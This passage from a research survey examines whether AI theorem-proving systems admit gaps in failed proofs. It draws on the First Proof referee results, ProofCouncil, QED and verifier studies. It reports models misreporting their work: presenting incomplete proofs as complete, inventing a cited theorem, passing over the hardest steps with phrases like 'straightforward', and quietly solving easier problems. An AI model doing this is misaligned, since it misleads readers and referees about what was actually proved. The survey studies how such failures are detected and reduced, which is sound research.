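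These percentages are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each cutoff using the same solutions they tested. In a fairer check on competition problems, they set the cutoff on separate solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting could not reject any invalid proofs at the same target.

OSVerify passes or rejects a whole proof, but it bases every rejection on a particular claim and a reason for doubting it. Showing that claim to the author or reader would turn the rejection into a flag.

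### A gap for one reader but not another

All these measures assume that experts agree on what counts as a gap. Under the instructions for OSVerify's error finder, a missing justification counts if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not supply the justification by standard methods. Routine algebra and well-known theorems cited without proof don't count.

In the factorial proof, everything after step 2 depends on 2p > n, so "clearly 2p > n" meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the reader. A number theorist will think of Bertrand's postulate within seconds, while a student who has never seen it is unlikely to find a proof. To apply the rule, someone must first decide which of them is the competent reader.

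The steps a reader can't derive can also differ from those the model can't. If a model has no proof of 2p > n and flags the step, a number theorist may count the flag as a false alarm. If another model works out the proof in its private reasoning but writes only "clearly 2p > n", it has nothing to flag, but a student will still find a gap. Scoring flags against experts' labels alone would penalise the first model for an honest flag. An evaluation could avoid this by recording separately whether the model can derive the step and whether the intended reader can. An expert can also resolve an unnecessary flag like the one on 2p > n quickly, so it should count for less than one that takes an hour to resolve.

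Experts' labels contain mistakes too. Nie and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of 200 solutions that mathematicians had labelled step by step. Of the 42 solutions labelled valid, they changed five to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Four contained a false step, and the fifth left out half of the proof, which takes over a page in the official solution.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) examines a verifier that lacks an expert's background. The verifier tries to expand each step into a more detailed derivation and to support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. It marks a step "verified" if this succeeds, marks it "flawed" if it finds an explicit error, and otherwise leaves it "open". An "open" label means only that the verifier could not derive the step, not that the step is wrong.

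The test used 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. The verifier rejected all 10, whereas a model that judged each proof as a whole rejected 8. But the verifier also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these concerned a subgroup of a real semi-simple Lie group. Specialists in that area assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't require this, so the verifier did not assume it and could not complete the proof.

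A specialist would find that refusal pedantic, but a mathematician from another field might be glad of it, and a single sentence in the proof would settle the matter. The main problem is that the verifier rejects a whole proof after five rounds without progress, so its verdict no longer shows whether a step was wrong or merely open. Reporting "open: is this group linear?" would have taken a few seconds of the specialist's time. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary proofs.

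### Failed proofs in First Proof

Research problems are a good test of whether models admit gaps, because they are hard without anyone having deleted a premise. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. In their trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt each. This first round was open to anyone and had no formal grading, so it does not show how often models admit failure.

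Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia also produced proofs for this round, and Sun used some of the correct ones as test cases. Because these proofs are correct, they can't show what Aletheia reports when it fails.

The second round was much more systematic. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, and two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system wrote it. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were programs that call a model many times. ProofCouncil and UCLA's Moonshot mainly call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus mainly calls Gemini 3.1 Pro.

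Of 39 submissions, 17 passed with at most minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. The table counts the last two groups as failures. The final column shows how many of these failures admitted that the solution was incomplete, according to the editors' summaries.

| System | Passed | Failed | Failures that admitted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 5 | 1 |
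| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus | 1 | 9 | 3 |

That makes 5 admissions in 22 failures, or 23%. A sixth submission, also from Momus, contained some sign that an error had been noticed. The summaries describe no outright refusals. Two of the failed submissions answered a different or weaker question. The other 14 had false claims, missing justifications or wrong citations, and the summaries mention no admission in any of them.

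The true rate could be somewhat higher, since the editors were summarising the referees' opinions and had no reason to record every admission. But the Momus figures may overstate what its model admitted, because a technical fault disrupted its run and the controlling program inserted some "Disclaimer" statements into the output. Excluding Momus, the count is 2 in 13.

Other systems can also confuse technical faults with judgements. In a run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 Pro prover declared a problem solved and wrongly claimed that a known bound could be improved. Two of three verifiers found the proof wrong. The third returned a software error, which the system recorded as another rejection. That was a safe default for deciding whether to accept the proof, but anyone who later counted rejections would overstate the number of mathematical objections as three instead of two.

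### Admitted gaps and invented citations

The admissions in First Proof varied in quality, and an honest one could still leave the reader with nearly all the work. On a problem about random processes, Moonshot assembled several conditions that would imply the result and acknowledged that it had proved none of them. ProofCouncil reduced a geometry problem to a complicated inequality and stated that it had not proved the main result. The referees saw real progress in the first half of the submission, but no reason to think that the inequality was true or easier than the original problem.

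Momus labeled one solution as partial at the start but wrote much of it as though it were complete. A reader who skipped the opening would have missed the warning.

The hidden gaps were often faulty citations. On the same geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author and derived the result from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. In another case, the same system called one property the "key point" of its proof. It then cited a result that establishes the property almost everywhere, but the proof needed it everywhere. The editors note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

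A citation hides a missing step particularly well because it looks like a reason until somebody checks it, whereas a reader can see that "clearly" gives no reason.

ProofCouncil's failed solution to a matroid problem comes closest to the true but underivable step in the factorial proof. ProofCouncil claimed that a fact appears in the literature and cited two references, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. If ProofCouncil had marked the claim as unproved, the referees would have known from the start where the difficulty lay.

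ProofCouncil's geometry proof was openly partial and ChatGPT's proof relied on an invented theorem, but both received the grade "reject". The written reviews describe the two proofs very differently. If the grades alone were used as a training signal, however, they would have the same fault as an outcome reward, because they would not favor admitting a gap over inventing a theorem.

One problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and even the people who wrote it had only a partial answer. The referees accepted ProofCouncil's partial answer with minor revisions. It proved some cases and gave counterexamples in others.

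### ProofCouncil on open problems

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) also tried their system on 30 open problems from mathematical researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich. One model writes the proof and another criticises it. The writing model keeps failed attempts and partial results in a separate notes file, and must label the proof complete or incomplete. If the critic accepts the proof, a fresh copy of the critic that hasn't seen the earlier discussion must accept it too.

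Researchers reviewed 21 of the results:

| Reviewers' judgement | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete | 2 |
| Meaningful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but no progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem | 2 |

No reviewer reported a false proof of the stated problem. This suggests that most of the 12 results in the third and fourth rows did not claim to be complete, which would be a far better record than that of the First Proof failures. The table doesn't show how clearly each result identified what was missing. Some mainly explained why the problem was hard, which is honest but may be of little use to someone who has already worked on it.

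The evidence comes from the system's developers, who adjusted its prompts between runs. Nobody reviewed six of the results, and a mathematician with other work to do may not check an unfinished argument as closely as a referee would. In First Proof, where the checking was stricter, the same system had three failures and flagged only one of them.

The two easier problems are another kind of unmarked gap. The critic interprets the question the same way as the author, so it is unlikely to notice that both have misread it. Only someone who knows what the question was meant to ask can detect the misreading.

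The fresh critic was useful when the first critic had become too familiar with the proof. On a First Proof problem about operator algebras, the original critic accepted the proof in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected it each time. ProofCouncil submitted the proof anyway, and the referees asked for major revisions. The editors' summary mentions no warning in the proof, so the system's good evidence that it was incomplete apparently didn't reach the reader.

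On the matroid problem, a critic accepted the unsupported claim. Schmitt and colleagues later showed the submission to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak step but recommended only minor revisions. It did not report that a substantial part was missing until it had seen the human solution.

The critic also made the opposite mistake by rejecting the partial answer about the probability inequality in every round, though the referees passed it. A critic that checks only whether a solution is complete will treat an honest partial result as a failure.

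### Skipping the hardest step

The First Proof referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine arguments in detail and passed over the hardest ones. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on research problems. The models often identified what they needed to prove, then wrote phrases such as "it is straightforward to verify" instead of proving it. This matters for training because a model that can identify the hard step already has some of the information it needs to flag it.

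They list seven ways in which proof attempts fail. Three of them hide gaps from the reader, and QED, their system for proving theorems, has a countermeasure for each:

| Failure | Countermeasure in QED |
|---|---|
| Skipping the hardest step while elaborating easy ones | The prover must tag the key original steps, and a verifier enforces this |
| Inventing or misstating a cited theorem | A verifier compares the cited statement with the source |
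| Changing the problem to make it easier | A verifier compares the problem statement word by word |

The other failures come from how the system organises the work. A model that checks its own proof tends to accept it, and a single verifier with too many things to check misses some of them. Models abandon a plan when one step becomes difficult, and a system that relies on one model has all of that model's blind spots.

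The tags on key steps are close to flags, but they mark difficult steps, whether or not the model has derived them. In the factorial proof, step 2 should get a tag even when the model derives it correctly from Bertrand's postulate. A tag would still direct the reader to the right line. Comparing problem statements should catch a changed quantifier or an added assumption, but it won't catch a model that copies the question exactly and misunderstands it, as ProofCouncil did twice.

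An and colleagues tested the system on 18 research projects, and it solved five. With GPT-5.5, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. Even if the 17 cases were independent, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 16%. They may not be independent, since several of the accepted proofs may concern the same project. The result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates openly admitted a gap, or how many were correct.

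A proof can also contain unmarked mistakes even when its conclusion is right. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, this time with leading closed models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. OpenAI's own models had already checked these finished papers, so admitting known gaps would not have warned readers about these errors.

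### Asking for partial results

The easiest way to get more admissions may be to ask for them. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes an open-source system for proving theorems in Lean. One of the system's prompts has a section headed "Honesty About Completeness", which tells the model not to guess or write a solution with hidden gaps. If the model can't find a complete solution, it should present only significant partial results that it can prove, such as one full case of the problem. The answer must begin with a verdict on whether the solution is complete or partial.

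This instruction deals with a problem that many prompts create. If a prompt asks only for a proof, an incomplete answer looks like disobedience. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's prompt in First Proof went further and told it not to return until it had a complete proof. According to the editors' summaries, it didn't admit a gap in any of its five failed attempts. ProofCouncil and Moonshot, which use mainly the same model with different instructions, admitted a gap in only two of their eight. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the prompt was to blame.

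No controlled study seems to have measured how such an instruction affects research proofs. A warning in the prompt helped small models notice deleted premises, but those gaps are easier to notice than missing derivations.

In 2025, OpenAI described a model that recognised it could not solve a problem. The account is encouraging, but it is the developer's anecdote about one case and does not show how often the same model failed without noticing.

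A direct test would give one model the same problems with and without the instruction and have experts sort the results into complete proofs, false proofs, stated partial results and refusals. The test would need about 40 failed proofs under each prompt to reliably detect a rise in admissions from 20% to 50% of failures. The second round of First Proof produced 22 failed proofs from all four systems combined. The experts would also have to count the complete proofs, because a model with permission to stop might give up on problems it would otherwise have solved.
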